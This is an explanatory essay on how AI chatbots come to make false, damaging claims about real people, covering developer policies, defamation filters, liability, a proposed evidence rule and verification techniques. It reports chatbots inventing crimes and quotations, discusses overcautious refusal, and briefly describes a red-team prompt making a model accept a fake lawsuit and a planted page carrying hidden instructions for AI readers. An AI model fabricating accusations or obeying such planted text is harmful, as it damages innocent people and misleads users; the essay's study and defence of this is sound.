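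OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec states how the company wants its models to behave and does not claim that they already do. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports the company's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version. When OpenAI tested its models' compliance with the Spec, the later GPT-5 models, which it has since replaced, scored in the mid-to-high 80s. If models followed a provenance requirement no more reliably than that, they would break it in more than one relevant answer in ten. This is a reason to enforce such a rule with separate software as well as training.

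### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to an experienced professional who doesn't need a checklist. They say Claude should be calibrated and admit when it doesn't know something. Like OpenAI's rules, this guidance doesn't require a source.

The constitution also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does without instructions than for what it is asked to do. Under a standard like this, ChatGPT's unrequested murder story about Holmen would need much more justification than a complaint that a user asked it to help write.

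Other passages discourage excessive caution. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, and it doesn't regard an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. Askell and Carlsmith reject a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" kind of help. If a client asks about a financial adviser who has been convicted of stealing from clients, an answer that mentions only "some concerns" is too vague to help.

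A company that prefers judgment to rules may still have reason to adopt a fixed rule about accusations. Askell and Carlsmith think clear rules make most sense when errors are so harmful that people need to be able to predict and check the model's behaviour, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would reward people for manipulating the model. Damaging claims about private people seem to meet all three conditions. A false claim that someone was convicted of a crime can get them fired, models are least reliable about obscure people, and a business could gain by convincing a chatbot that its competitor is a cheat.

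A serious argument against such a rule is that it could affect the model's broader character. Anthropic's current understanding is that training even a narrow behaviour can have this effect. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations might come to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A model that must produce a document before it says anything bad about anyone could develop the same priorities. Explaining the rule's purpose in training might help, as might limiting it to claims about identifiable people, which would leave the model free to criticise a policy or a novel.

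Both companies may have more detailed rules that they don't publish. OpenAI warns that the public Spec may leave out some details, and Anthropic gives Claude extra guidelines on particular subjects.

### Google, Meta and xAI

In 2025, Google's guidelines for its Gemini chatbot aimed to prevent factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. They did not list reputation, although a false claim of fraud can damage a firm's finances. Meta's terms of use for its Llama models prohibit users from generating defamatory content. This helps against someone who sets out to smear an ex-husband, but a user who asks an innocent question and receives a false answer has not broken the terms.

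Among the developers, xAI came closest to asking for evidence. It publishes some of the standing instructions it gives its chatbot, Grok, and in 2025 these told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were "well substantiated". But xAI didn't explain what counts as substantiation. The instruction mainly gave Grok permission to be provocative, and it's unclear whether it applied to an ordinary question about a plumber. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks, xAI removed the line from the instructions for Grok's replies on the social network X. The Hamburg court issued its order over Grok's claim about Campact that September.

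### Why a filter can't recognise a false accusation

Many developers also run a model's answers through a safety filter, a separate program that sorts text into categories of harm and can block it. Meta's Llama Guard 3, released in 2024, is a language model trained to do this. Its defamation category covers responses that are "both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation". Meta took its categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium whose AILuminate benchmark measures how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. MLCommons defines defamation in much the same way.

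Meta's category refers to a living person, which leaves out companies, so Google's false statements about the two Munich publishers would fall outside it. The words "verifiably false" create a bigger difficulty, because a filter that reads only the conversation cannot check whether a claim is true. The sentence "In 2019 a court convicted him of stealing from his employer" would read the same whether it correctly summarized a judgment or was invented. A threat or a bomb recipe is different because the filter can recognize the danger from the text alone.

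Suppose a system makes 1,000 accusations against little-known people, of which 900 are true and 100 false, and the filter can't distinguish them. If the filter blocks half, it will on average stop 50 false accusations and 450 true ones. One in ten of those that get through will still be false. A stricter setting blocks more of both kinds but doesn't improve that proportion.

A filter can do somewhat better with famous people because it has learned facts about them in training. It may have learned that a certain president never went to prison, but its training data is unlikely to contain anything about Holmen. When Meta released Llama Guard 3, it warned that some categories, including defamation, may require factual, up-to-date knowledge, and it recommended more complex systems where the risk matters. A filter that also received the source document could compare the claim with it, but would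 then be doing an entailment check, an automatic test of whether a passage supports a sentence.

### The Apertus test

Few developers publish tests of whether their models defame private people. One exception is the team behind Apertus, a family of openly released models whose development is led by two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report a manual test they ran on Apertus 1.5 before its October release. They treated defamation mainly as a problem of invented facts, pairing the MLCommons category for defamation with the US standards agency's category for "confabulation".

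The testers imagined a user who looks up a real person and gets an answer that is partly wrong and damaging. In one scenario, they used a two-stage prompt to try to get the model to accept a nonexistent lawsuit as real. In the other, they checked whether the model would write a biography with enough correct details to identify a private person and false details about their life. This danger is realistic because the correct details in the answer Holmen received tied the murder story to him.

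The tests were in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. Serbian stood in for low-resource languages, which have relatively little text available for training. In the biography scenario, the model refused in the vast majority of cases. When it did answer, it added disclaimers or wrote something that nobody could reasonably connect with a real person. But the results varied considerably by language and name. In the lawsuit scenario, the model almost always rejected the false premise, except in Serbian.

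In Serbian, the model also failed to warn users consistently about harmful health advice. This suggests a general weakness in that language rather than one specific to lawsuits. A company that tests its safeguards only in English may therefore be giving Serbian speakers, and the people they ask about, much less protection than it thinks. The team judged the model better than other commonly used open models and did not delay the release.

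These results are encouraging but hard to weigh. Xu and colleagues give no counts of names, prompts or failures, so nobody can compare Apertus with another model on this test. A model could also pass by refusing every question about a private person, and the released versions of Apertus refuse many borderline requests of other kinds. A test of a provenance requirement would need to pair cases where the model has a court judgment against someone and should report it with cases where it has no evidence about a similar person and should say so.

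### Could leaving out a check be negligent?

Developers might adopt stricter rules if they could be sued for not having them. Eugene Volokh, who had reproduced Bing's false summary about Battle, proposed a basis for such lawsuits in *Large Libel Models?* (2023). A manufacturer can be negligent if it sells a dangerous design when a safer one was reasonably available, and Volokh proposed applying the same reasoning to chatbots. If a provider could feasibly have checked its system's output for a certain kind of error and didn't, a court might find the design negligent.

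Quotations are the clearest example. They make an accusation more believable because they imply that somebody really wrote those words. They are also easy to check, since software can search for the exact words in the training data or on the web and remove any quotation it can't find. When Volokh asked ChatGPT for cases of sexual harassment by law professors and requested quotations from newspapers, it falsely accused Jonathan Turley and quoted a supposed *Washington Post* passage. A search for that passage would have found nothing.

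Because the proposal concerns specific precautions, it avoids the Georgia judge's objection in *Walters* to making a provider liable for every error. The Model Spec might help a plaintiff, since OpenAI named damaging falsehoods about people as a risk it foresaw. Foreseeing the risk would not show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and companies might publish fewer rules if courts used them to support plaintiffs' claims.

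One objection is that checking quotations would catch only a small share of false accusations. Bing's summary of Battle didn't depend on an invented quotation, and a genuine quotation can be about somebody else. This makes the check less useful, but courts could apply the same reasoning to other checks, such as comparing an accusation with the page it cites.

A check can also seem more feasible in hindsight than it was, because after a scandal an expert can nearly always describe a program that would have prevented it. A jury won't see the thousands of correct answers that the same program would have blocked, and a company afraid of being sued may stop its system from discussing anyone's misconduct. Courts could reduce this danger by asking for evidence of how often the proposed check wrongly blocks true statements and what it costs.

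It's harder to say who should do the checking when a model is openly released. The Apertus team publishes its models for others to download and run. It can train a model to be careful, but a quotation check is separate software that needs web access, and the team can't make every user install it. The duty to check would fit better on the company that offers the model to the public. American law limits the proposal further. Public figures have to prove actual malice, so proving negligent design would mostly help private people.

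### A provenance requirement written as a rule

A workable rule has to specify how an AI system should handle different people, accusations and kinds of evidence.

A system may make a damaging factual assertion only if it has the text of an identifiable source that supports the assertion. Users and developers cannot waive this rule.

1. Find out whose claim it is. If users are describing their own experience and want help with the wording, help them, present it as their account, and add no accusations of your own. If they ask whether an accusation is true, or ask a question that assumes it is, apply the rest of the rule before answering.
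2. Confirm the identity. Something besides the name must match, such as an age, an address or an employer.
3. Judge the seriousness. For a minor complaint, such as late deliveries, report what one identifiable source says and name the source. For a crime, fraud, abuse or professional misconduct, follow the table below.
4. Look for later developments. Search for an appeal, an acquittal, a correction or a denial, and include what you find.
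5. If the evidence is missing, abstain. When the user has raised the accusation, say that you found no reliable evidence for it and where you looked, without suggesting that the person is guilty or that you have cleared them. When the user hasn't raised it, leave it out and don't mention it.

| Best evidence for a serious claim | Public figure or organisation | Private person |
|---|---|---|
| Court judgment or regulator's decision | State the finding, with its date | State the finding if it is relevant to the question |
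| Reliable news report that sought the accused's response | Attribute it and include the response | Attribute it only if the report names the person and the question calls for it |
| Lawsuit or criminal charge, with no ruling | Report what it alleges and what stage it has reached | Leave it out |
| Anonymous posts, or nothing | Abstain | Abstain |

The table is more permissive than Wikipedia's policy, which normally keeps accusations against private people out of articles unless they have been convicted. A chatbot can consider why someone is asking, and a job applicant has a good reason to learn that two employees told a newspaper their manager groped them. It will sometimes be hard to decide whether a person is public or private, and the answer can depend on the subject. A head teacher is a public figure for questions about the school's money but not for questions about her marriage.

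Suppose a landlord asks whether a flat applicant has ever been evicted. The system finds an eviction lawsuit against someone of the same name in the same city, with no ruling or other details. That isn't enough to pass the identity check, and even if the applicant's old address matched, the table would exclude an undecided lawsuit. The system should answer that it found no reliable evidence that this applicant was evicted, that it searched only public court listings and news, and that a previous landlord's reference would be more informative. It shouldn't mention the lawsuit, because the landlord would probably assume it was about the applicant.

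Suppose a homeowner asks an AI system whether a local roofing firm cheats its customers. The system finds a regulator's decision fining the firm for charging three customers for work it never did, and the licence number in the decision matches the firm's. It also finds a dozen anonymous reviews calling the owner a crook, and a news report that the firm has appealed. The system should state the fine, the reason and the date, and add that an appeal is pending. It should not repeat the reviewers' accusation or conclude from three cases that the firm routinely cheats its customers.

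Suppose a patient wants help writing a review that says her dentist billed her for a filling he never did. The system should help her describe what happened without asking for the invoice, since she was there and the review is hers. If she then asks it to add whether other patients have sued him, that sentence would rest entirely on the system's research, because she knows of no lawsuits. The dentist is a private person for this purpose. If the system finds one undecided lawsuit, it should leave the lawsuit out of the review and tell her that it found no court ruling against him.

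## How can a system check a claim against evidence before stating it?

A provider can enforce the provenance requirement with software that checks the model's draft before the user sees it. The software would work through these steps:

1. Find every sentence in the draft that makes a damaging factual assertion, and let the rest through.
2. Split those sentences into single claims.
3. Search for documents about each claim, including later ones that might contradict it.
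4. Work out which person each document is about, and set aside documents about anyone else.
5. Run an entailment check on each claim against the remaining documents.
6. Weigh how reliable, independent and recent those documents are.
7. State the claim, attribute it to a source, soften it to what the evidence supports, or withhold it. Then reread the whole answer for accusations that it implies without stating.

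Researchers have built versions of most of these steps, though mainly for ordinary facts rather than accusations.

### Finding and splitting the claims

Another language model can do the first step, detecting damaging factual assertions, if its instructions define the term. This is easier than filtering for defamation because the model only has to find accusations, not judge whether they are true, so it can work from the text alone. It should also flag borderline sentences, since a false alarm at this stage only leads to an unnecessary check.

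The system first has to notice that a sentence is about a person. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) tests this with real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, an organisation, a syndrome, a bacterium or a mineral. The names appear in roughly 60,000 short texts that would make sense whether the name referred to a person or to one of these other things. If a detector mistook someone's surname for a town, the system would skip every later step for accusations against that person.

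The second step is necessary because one sentence can mix supported and invented claims. "The owner, a former councillor, paid a fine for fraud in 2021" makes at least four claims. FActScore, a 2023 measure of accuracy, has a language model split a text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information. It then checks each fact against a source such as Wikipedia and reports the percentage that the source supports. This percentage is useful for comparing models, but it would be a dangerous basis for deciding whether to release an answer, because every damaging claim has to be supported. A biography with 19 supported facts and one invented conviction would score 95 percent.

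### Writing from sources or checking afterwards

The most common way to ground an answer is to retrieve documents first, then tell the model to use only the retrieved passages and cite them, but the model may not follow these instructions.

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, measures how well models follow an instruction to rely only on a document they are given. Each model receives the instruction, a request, and a document of up to 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 words (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). Two other language models judge the response, which fails if it contains a single unsupported claim or dodges the question. For example, when a user asked for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, a response that called it clean "but it has some challenges too" failed for vagueness. The best score in December 2025 was 74.2 percent,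 by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In March 2026 GPT-5.2 led with 76.17 percent (Doroshenko, 2026, according to *AI Benchmark Digest*), so by the judges' count the leading model still failed about one request in four.

A second method is to select the quotations first and write only from them. Attribute First, then Generate, an early example from 2024, marks the relevant passages in the documents, plans which of them each sentence will use, and then writes the sentences one at a time from the marked text. A person can check each sentence quickly because its source is a line or two rather than a whole article. But a short quotation can omit important context, such as a denial in the next paragraph or a middle name in the first paragraph that distinguishes the person from someone with the same name.

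A third method checks and revises a finished draft. In RARR, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, a language model writes questions about the draft, searches for answers, and edits the draft where the evidence disagrees, changing as little as possible. This works even if the model that wrote the draft had no documents. The preference for small edits is risky for accusations. A draft might falsely state that a court jailed a woman in 2015, and a search might find someone else with the same name who was jailed in 2016. The smallest edit would change the year and keep the false accusation, so a system that revises damaging claims has to be able to delete them.

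Developers can also reward supported answers in training. DeepMind's GopherCite, from 2022, learned to answer questions with a quotation attached. People rated whether the answers were plausible and whether the quotations supported them, and the training reinforced the kind of answer they preferred.

Later work applies the idea to models that search several times before answering. Training often rewards these models only for a correct final answer, which doesn't guarantee that they used what they found. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared two small search models on the same questions. One answered 48 percent correctly and the other 47 percent. But when a language model judged whether their reasoning properly used the retrieved text, the first passed 69 percent of the time and the second only 26 percent. Zhou and colleagues then trained a model with extra rewards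 for reasoning that draws on the retrieved text and for answers that follow from the reasoning. Compared with a similar model, its reasoning was around 14 percent more faithful to the retrieved text, its answers were around 7.7 percent more faithful to its reasoning, and its accuracy was higher.

Those gains suggest that developers can make a model stick to its evidence without sacrificing accuracy. However, a model trained on an automated judge's scores can learn to make errors the judge doesn't detect. For example, if the judge doesn't check whom a document is about, an answer that treats two people as one loses no points for it.

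### How reliable is an entailment check?

An entailment check should find that "Police arrested the director in March and released him without charge" supports "Police arrested the director" but not "Police charged the director". Some checkers are small models trained on thousands of labelled pairs, and others are general language models instructed to act as judges. Companies already sell such checks. With Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, a developer submits a draft answer, a list of facts to check it against, and a threshold for citations. The developer is responsible for choosing the right facts.

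Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, 2026) collected 3,224 answers that three language models had written from supplied documents, to test several kinds of checker. Trained annotators labelled each answer sentence by sentence and found that 35 percent of the answers contained something the documents contradicted or didn't mention. A general language model acting as judge did best. It caught 82 percent of the faulty answers, but 40 percent of the answers it flagged were not faulty.

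In the earlier example of 1,000 accusations, of which 100 are false, a checker with these error rates would stop about 82 of the false ones and about 260 of the 900 true ones, assuming the false accusations are the ones without support. Fewer than 3 percent of the accusations that got through would be false, down from 10 percent. The defamation filter could not lower that share. The system can also send a stopped sentence back for the model to rewrite closer to its source, rather than discard it.

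The judge in this test was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Newer models may well do better, but long documents are likely to remain a problem. The judge's F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flagged errors that are real, was 0.71 for documents under 1,000 characters and 0.62 for those over 5,000. Court judgments and long newspaper investigations easily exceed that length. People also found the task hard, and a single annotator was right about 77 percent of the time.

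Buyers of checking software should ask what errors the seller tested it on. One specially trained checker scored 0.996 on an older benchmark, where researchers had produced the errors by telling a model to write wrong answers. The same type of checker scored no higher than 0.67 on errors that models had made on their own.

The judges behind the FACTS scores also make mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses, 252 rated grounded and 68 ungrounded. The published rates imply that GPT-5 wrongly rejected 69 of the grounded responses and passed 22 of the ungrounded ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected only 42 grounded responses but passed 35 ungrounded ones, more than half. If the two judges made mistakes at the same rates on the leaderboard, a model whose responses were always grounded would score only about 78 percent. This estimate is rough, because judges'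 error rates depend on whose answers they are grading, but it suggests that GPT-5.2's 76 percent may be better than it sounds. Judges' errors also make scores from different versions of the benchmark hard to compare. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8 percent, apparently under the first version's judges.

### Two women called Jane Doe

Even a perfect entailment check can approve a defamatory answer. Suppose a charity wants to appoint an accountant from Leeds as its treasurer. Call her Jane Doe. A trustee asks a chatbot about her, and the search returns two pages: her firm's staff page, and a Bristol newspaper's report from 2016 about a different Jane Doe. The model writes:

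"Jane Doe is an accountant who advises small charities. She joined a Leeds firm in 2019. In 2016 a court jailed her for two years for stealing £80,000 from her employer."

The software splits the draft into claims and checks each one against the two pages.

| Claim | Page that supports it | Whom the page is about |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Doe is an accountant | Staff page | The accountant |
| Jane Doe advises small charities | Staff page | The accountant |
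| Jane Doe joined a Leeds firm in 2019 | Staff page | The accountant |
| A court jailed Jane Doe for two years in 2016 | Newspaper | The other woman |
| Jane Doe stole £80,000 from her employer | Newspaper | The other woman |

All five claims pass, even though the answer accuses an innocent woman of theft. Splitting the sentences made this harder to notice, because "her" in the draft meant the accountant, while "Jane Doe" in the separated claim could be anyone with that name. The claim passes because the newspaper does report that a Jane Doe went to prison.

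Bing's summary of Jeffery Battle went wrong in much the same way, and *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) showed that models can easily be led to merge people who share a name. The study took 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average, and had five language models write biographies from retrieved passages. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death to an American football coach, but the biography scored 100 percent because each fact had support. A biography that combined three men called John Hemming also scored 100 percent. The four openly released models tended to merge people, while ChatGPT did much better. All five models are old now, but the scoring method would miss this kind of error whichever model made it.

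To fix this, Chiang and Lee group the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, find the real person who best fits the group, and check every claim against that person's page alone. The combined John Hemming then scores 71 percent. In the Jane Doe example, the accountant fits best because three of the five claims describe her. Her staff page doesn't mention a prison sentence, so both claims about the theft fail.

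A chatbot would need to change this method in two ways. Wikipedia has a separate page for each notable person, but the rest of the web isn't sorted by person, so the system would have to work out which documents are about the same person. It would also need to start from the person the user asked about rather than the person who best fits the draft. If the draft had contained four claims about the theft and only one about the accounting job, the convicted woman would have been the best fit, and the check would have removed the claim about the job and kept the claims about the theft.

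### How much identity evidence is enough?

One firm contradiction is enough to show that the thief and the accountant are different women. For example, the newspaper may have given the thief's age as 34 in 2016, while a professional register shows that the accountant was born in 1988. A match that nothing contradicts is harder to judge, because short articles and staff pages leave out most of the details that could contradict it.

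A rough calculation shows how much each matching detail is worth. Suppose 20 women in the country are called Jane Doe, and any of them is equally likely to be the one in the newspaper. With only the name to go on, the probability that it is the accountant is 1/20, or 5 percent. Now suppose the thief lived in the accountant's city, and one adult in 50 lives there. Among the other 19 women, the expected number who also live there is 19/50, or 0.38. The probability rises to

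1 / (1 + 0.38) ≈ 0.72

If the birth year also matches, and one adult in 50 was born in that year, the expected number of other women who fit falls to 0.38/50, or 0.0076. The probability is now above 99 percent.

A matching city alone would therefore not reach the 0.95 threshold from the gossip example, but a matching city and birth year together would. For a very rare name, one matching detail might be enough. The rule that something besides the name must match is a minimum, and common names require more matching details.

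The calculation assumes the details are independent, an assumption that fails for a mother and daughter with the same name and address. A system also rarely has a count of how many people share a name. Most of them may never have appeared on a public web page, so finding only one Jane Doe online doesn't mean only one exists.

### Can models tell people apart?

Models check claims much more accurately when the prompt includes the identifying details. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on 2,925 questions, each about two named scientists, with web search and other tools switched off. When the models had only the names, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37 percent, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, no model's error rate exceeded 3.4 percent, and six of the eight set-ups made no errors.

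Those profiles were complete and each covered a single person, unlike typical search results. *Cross-Source Reasoning-based Correction for Author Name Disambiguation* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models on finding papers that databases had assigned to the wrong author, often someone with the same name, and found the models of limited use. This task is closer to a chatbot's, because a chatbot has to sort documents by person before it has any profiles to compare.

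Shared context can also lead a system to confuse two people. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), two Claude models compared pairs of similar author names in transport research and judged whether each pair was one person. Both were highly confident that seven pairs were the same person, and a manual review confirmed six. The seventh pair was two researchers with the surname Kim and different given names. They shared several co-authors, and both models gave that more weight than the names. When the same clue misleads two models, their agreement isn't independent confirmation. A system checking an accusation could make a similar mistake by confusing a defendant with a victim or reporter who appears in the same court case.

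Banks need this technology because anti-money-laundering rules require them to look for damaging news about customers. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, built a system that searches for a customer's name, reads the top ten results, and scores how risky the person seems on a scale from 0 to 1. People under US sanctions averaged between 0.73 and 0.86, depending on the language model. People presumed harmless averaged below 0.03.

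That separation comes from a test that avoids the hardest cases. The harmless people were prolific computer scientists, whose work probably dominates a search for their names. A bookkeeper who shares a name with a fraudster would be a better test, because the top ten results might all be about the fraudster. The system's standard identity question also asks only whether a document "describes a person named" whatever the customer is called. For the Bristol newspaper report and the name Jane Doe, the correct answer is yes, even if the bank's customer is a different Jane Doe. The question should include whatever else the bank knows about its customer, such as a date of birth.

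If a system can't tell which person a name refers to, it can ask the user. *mimeo* (2026) describes software that collects an expert's public writings. Before collecting them, the software runs one web search and has a language model decide whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks a person. If no user is available, the software stops.

How to ask depends on the number of possible matches. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) uses three patterns: list two or three options with a short answer for each, list four to eight without details, and ask an open question if there are more. The first pattern would be a mistake for Jane Doe. Asking "Do you mean the accountant or the convicted thief?" would tell the trustee about a conviction that has nothing to do with the candidate, and might make the trustee suspicious of her anyway. Asking for an employer or a town avoids this.

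Requiring more certainty about identity can make a system withhold correct facts, as *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) found for an assistant that remembers facts about a user's contacts and projects. When the required probability was between 0.3 and 0.5, the assistant retrieved the right facts cleanly 97 percent of the time and almost never abstained. At 0.7, it abstained in 26 percent of cases and clean retrieval fell to 71 percent, because it rejected correct facts whenever no candidate was clearly ahead. Someone who asks when a meeting starts would rightly be annoyed by a refusal. An unnecessary refusal to repeat an accusation does less harm, so a provider could use the strict setting for accusations and the lenient one for meetings.

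The same assistant treats two names as one if every word of the shorter name appears in the longer one. This joins "halcyon" and "the halcyon", which both refer to one project, but it would also join Jane Doe and Jane Alice Doe, who may be different people. Storing information under a name alone creates a similar risk, which *DeepRefine* (2026) points out in databases that models build from documents. A record should include a birth year, an employer or another distinguishing detail from the start, because it may be impossible to separate two people's facts later.

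### Sources that are wrong, copied or out of date

The identity and entailment checks can both work correctly and still let through a planted lie. A competitor of the roofing firm could publish a page that falsely accuses it of fraud and gives its correct address and licence number. The page would pass both checks because it is about the right firm and supports the accusation word for word. It might also contain a hidden instruction for AI systems to treat it as an official record, so the software has to treat text from a web page as material to assess and never as a command.

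Assessing each page individually works better than using a list of approved publishers, which would block a planted page but also a careful local reporter who isn't on the list. The system can check whether a named organisation takes responsibility for the page and publishes corrections, whether the page cites documents the system can open, and whether the accused was asked to respond. None of these signs is proof, and a patient liar can fake some of them. For a serious accusation, the system can require a court record or a second, independent report.

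Reports of earlier AI errors can also mislead a system that checks claims against sources. Many reliable news sites have reported that ChatGPT falsely accused Holmen of murdering his sons, so their articles contain both his name and the accusation. Retrieval software usually cuts articles into passages, often of a few hundred words or less. A passage that quotes the chatbot's answer but omits the statement that it was false could seem to support the accusation. For damaging claims, the entailment check should therefore cover the whole article, or at least the headline and surrounding paragraphs, even though checkers do worse on long texts.

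Copied sources make weak evidence look strong. If three websites each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong and researched the story independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If two of them copied the third, the chance is still one in ten. AI has made it easy to reword a copied story, which removes the shared phrases that would reveal the copying but often keeps the mistakes. If five sites give the same wrong age for the accused, they probably all got it from one source.

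A record that was accurate when it was written can be seriously misleading later. British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or false accounting on the basis of faulty Post Office software called Horizon. In May 2024 the UK Parliament passed a law that quashed such convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland all at once. The old court reports are still online and correctly name the people convicted. Searching for one of those names with "cleared" or "acquitted" may find nothing, because the law applied to a class of cases and listed no names. The system would have to recognize that the conviction belongs to that class. If it couldn't check whether a conviction still stands, the answer should mention that.

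### Implied accusations

A system might write, "The treasurer resigned in March. In April the police began investigating missing money." Both sentences may be true and well sourced, but many readers would conclude that the treasurer is a suspect. An entailment check that tests each claim separately can't catch the accusation, because neither claim states it.

The final rereading is meant to find such cases. The software can ask a language model what an ordinary reader would conclude about each person in the answer, then check those conclusions like any other claim. If no source supports the suspicion, the system can separate the two facts or add the missing one, for example that the treasurer resigned because of illness. Chiang and Lee's method already does part of this by grouping claims by whom a reader would think they describe. It is hard to decide how suspicious the imagined reader should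 be, because a model that considered every possible inference would flag almost any paragraph that mentions both a person and a crime.

### Time and cost

Chernakov and colleagues' system sends a language model three questions about each of ten pages and then requests a verdict, so checking one name can take up to 31 model calls. A bank can wait for those calls when it accepts a new customer. But many chatbots display text as they generate it, which leaves no time to check a sentence before it appears.

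The provider can reduce the delay by running checks at the same time and by doing the quickest ones first. One search and one model call may show that a name is ambiguous, which makes the remaining checks pointless until the user clarifies who they mean. Saving results also helps, though a saved result about a criminal case has to expire in case the verdict changes. Most answers accuse nobody, so the detector is the only extra step for them.

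When an answer contains an accusation, the software has to hold back that sentence but can display the rest. It shouldn't show a gap or a note that it is checking for a criminal record, since the trustee would probably draw a conclusion about Jane Doe from either.

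## Do AI citations support the claims they are attached to?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what happened to the financier Bernard Madoff. The system retrieves a newspaper report of his guilty plea, and the model writes, "Madoff pleaded guilty to fraud in 2009", with a link to the report. The report confirms the sentence, so the answer has citation support. But the case was so famous that the model could have written the same sentence from its training data alone. If it did, and then added the link because the page seemed to fit, the citation lacks faithfulness, because the model didn't rely on the page to write the sentence.

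A reader can check whether a cited page supports a claim by opening the link. Faithfulness, meaning whether the model used the page to produce the claim, is harder to check because the answer and the page look the same either way. A faithful citation can still fail to support the claim if the model misread the page.

### Measuring support

The usual definition of support comes from Hannah Rashkin and colleagues, who called it attribution to identified sources. A statement passes if someone who has read the source could fairly repeat it after the words "According to this source". In 2023 a benchmark called ALCE introduced two automatic scores based on entailment checks, as Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein recount in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026). Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations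 that support their sentence.

Suppose a chatbot writes four sentences about a roofing firm and cites five pages.

| Sentence | Page cited | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm has traded since 2009 | Company register | Yes |
| The regulator fined it for billing three customers for work it never did | Regulator's decision | Yes |
| (same sentence) | Magazine article on roofing prices | No |
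| It has appealed against the fine | Local news report | Yes |
| A court convicted its owner of fraud in 2017 | News report of a police investigation | No |

Three of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 75 percent. Three of the five citations support their sentence, so precision is 60 percent.

Neither number shows that the unsupported sentence is the worst accusation in the answer. Precision would even rise to 3/4 if the system deleted the link to the police investigation but kept the sentence about the conviction, which would leave the owner no better off. A provider should therefore calculate recall for the damaging sentences alone. This answer has two, one about the fine and one about the conviction, and only the one about the fine is supported.

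Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang carried out the first well-known audit of AI citations in 2023. Human judges checked answers from four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about three quarters of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Those systems are now obsolete, but later auditors have mostly asked the same questions.

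### Audits of news answers and Google's AI Overviews

The widest audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists judged 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31 percent of them. The rate was 72 percent for Gemini, 24 percent for ChatGPT, and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity.

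These figures count whole answers, so they don't show how many sentences lacked support. An answer could also fail by giving no sources. The assistants were already improving. The EBU found that the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind had fallen from 51 percent in the BBC's earlier study to 37 percent in the BBC's newer results.

When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the answer contained several sourcing errors. Gemini replied that he allegedly had, according to a Radio France segment that was satire. The link led to a video from a British newspaper, *The Telegraph*, that contained none of the information in the answer. Gemini also cited a Wikipedia page, without linking to it, for a claim that Wikipedia attributed to "some media outlets".

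Google's AI Overviews did much better in a larger study. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 Overviews. A language model split the Overviews into claims, compared 98,020 of them with the cited pages, and judged that 11 percent lacked support. For 7 percent of the claims, none of the cited pages mentioned the claim. For 2.7 percent, a cited page contradicted it. For the remaining unsupported claims, the pages disagreed with each other. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's judgments and agreed with 98.

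The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower than the measured rate. The researchers couldn't read cited social media posts, and if all of those posts supported the claims, the rate would fall to about 5 percent. Some weather pages had also changed before the researchers saved them, so correct forecasts looked wrong.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found far weaker support in answers to health questions. The researchers sent Google 3,611 questions in September 2026 and compared the cited statements in its Overviews with the pages cited for them. An automatic classifier found support for 47 percent of the statements it could check. People who reviewed 100 of its verdicts were more lenient, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 57 percent, plus or minus about 12 points. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped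 their head, and the Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

The gap between the two studies probably exists because they counted different things. The subject of the questions doesn't explain it, because health was the best-supported topic in the first study, at about 95 percent. Their length doesn't explain it either, since the results for health changed little when the researchers kept only the shorter questions. Xu and colleagues tested small claims, about 13 to an Overview, and accepted support from any page the Overview cited. Agnoli and colleagues tested longer statements, about seven to an Overview, against only the pages attached to them. A longer statement has more details that may lack support, and the page that supports it may be attached to a different statement. The stricter method is better for an accusation, because a reader who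 wants to check it will open the link beside it.

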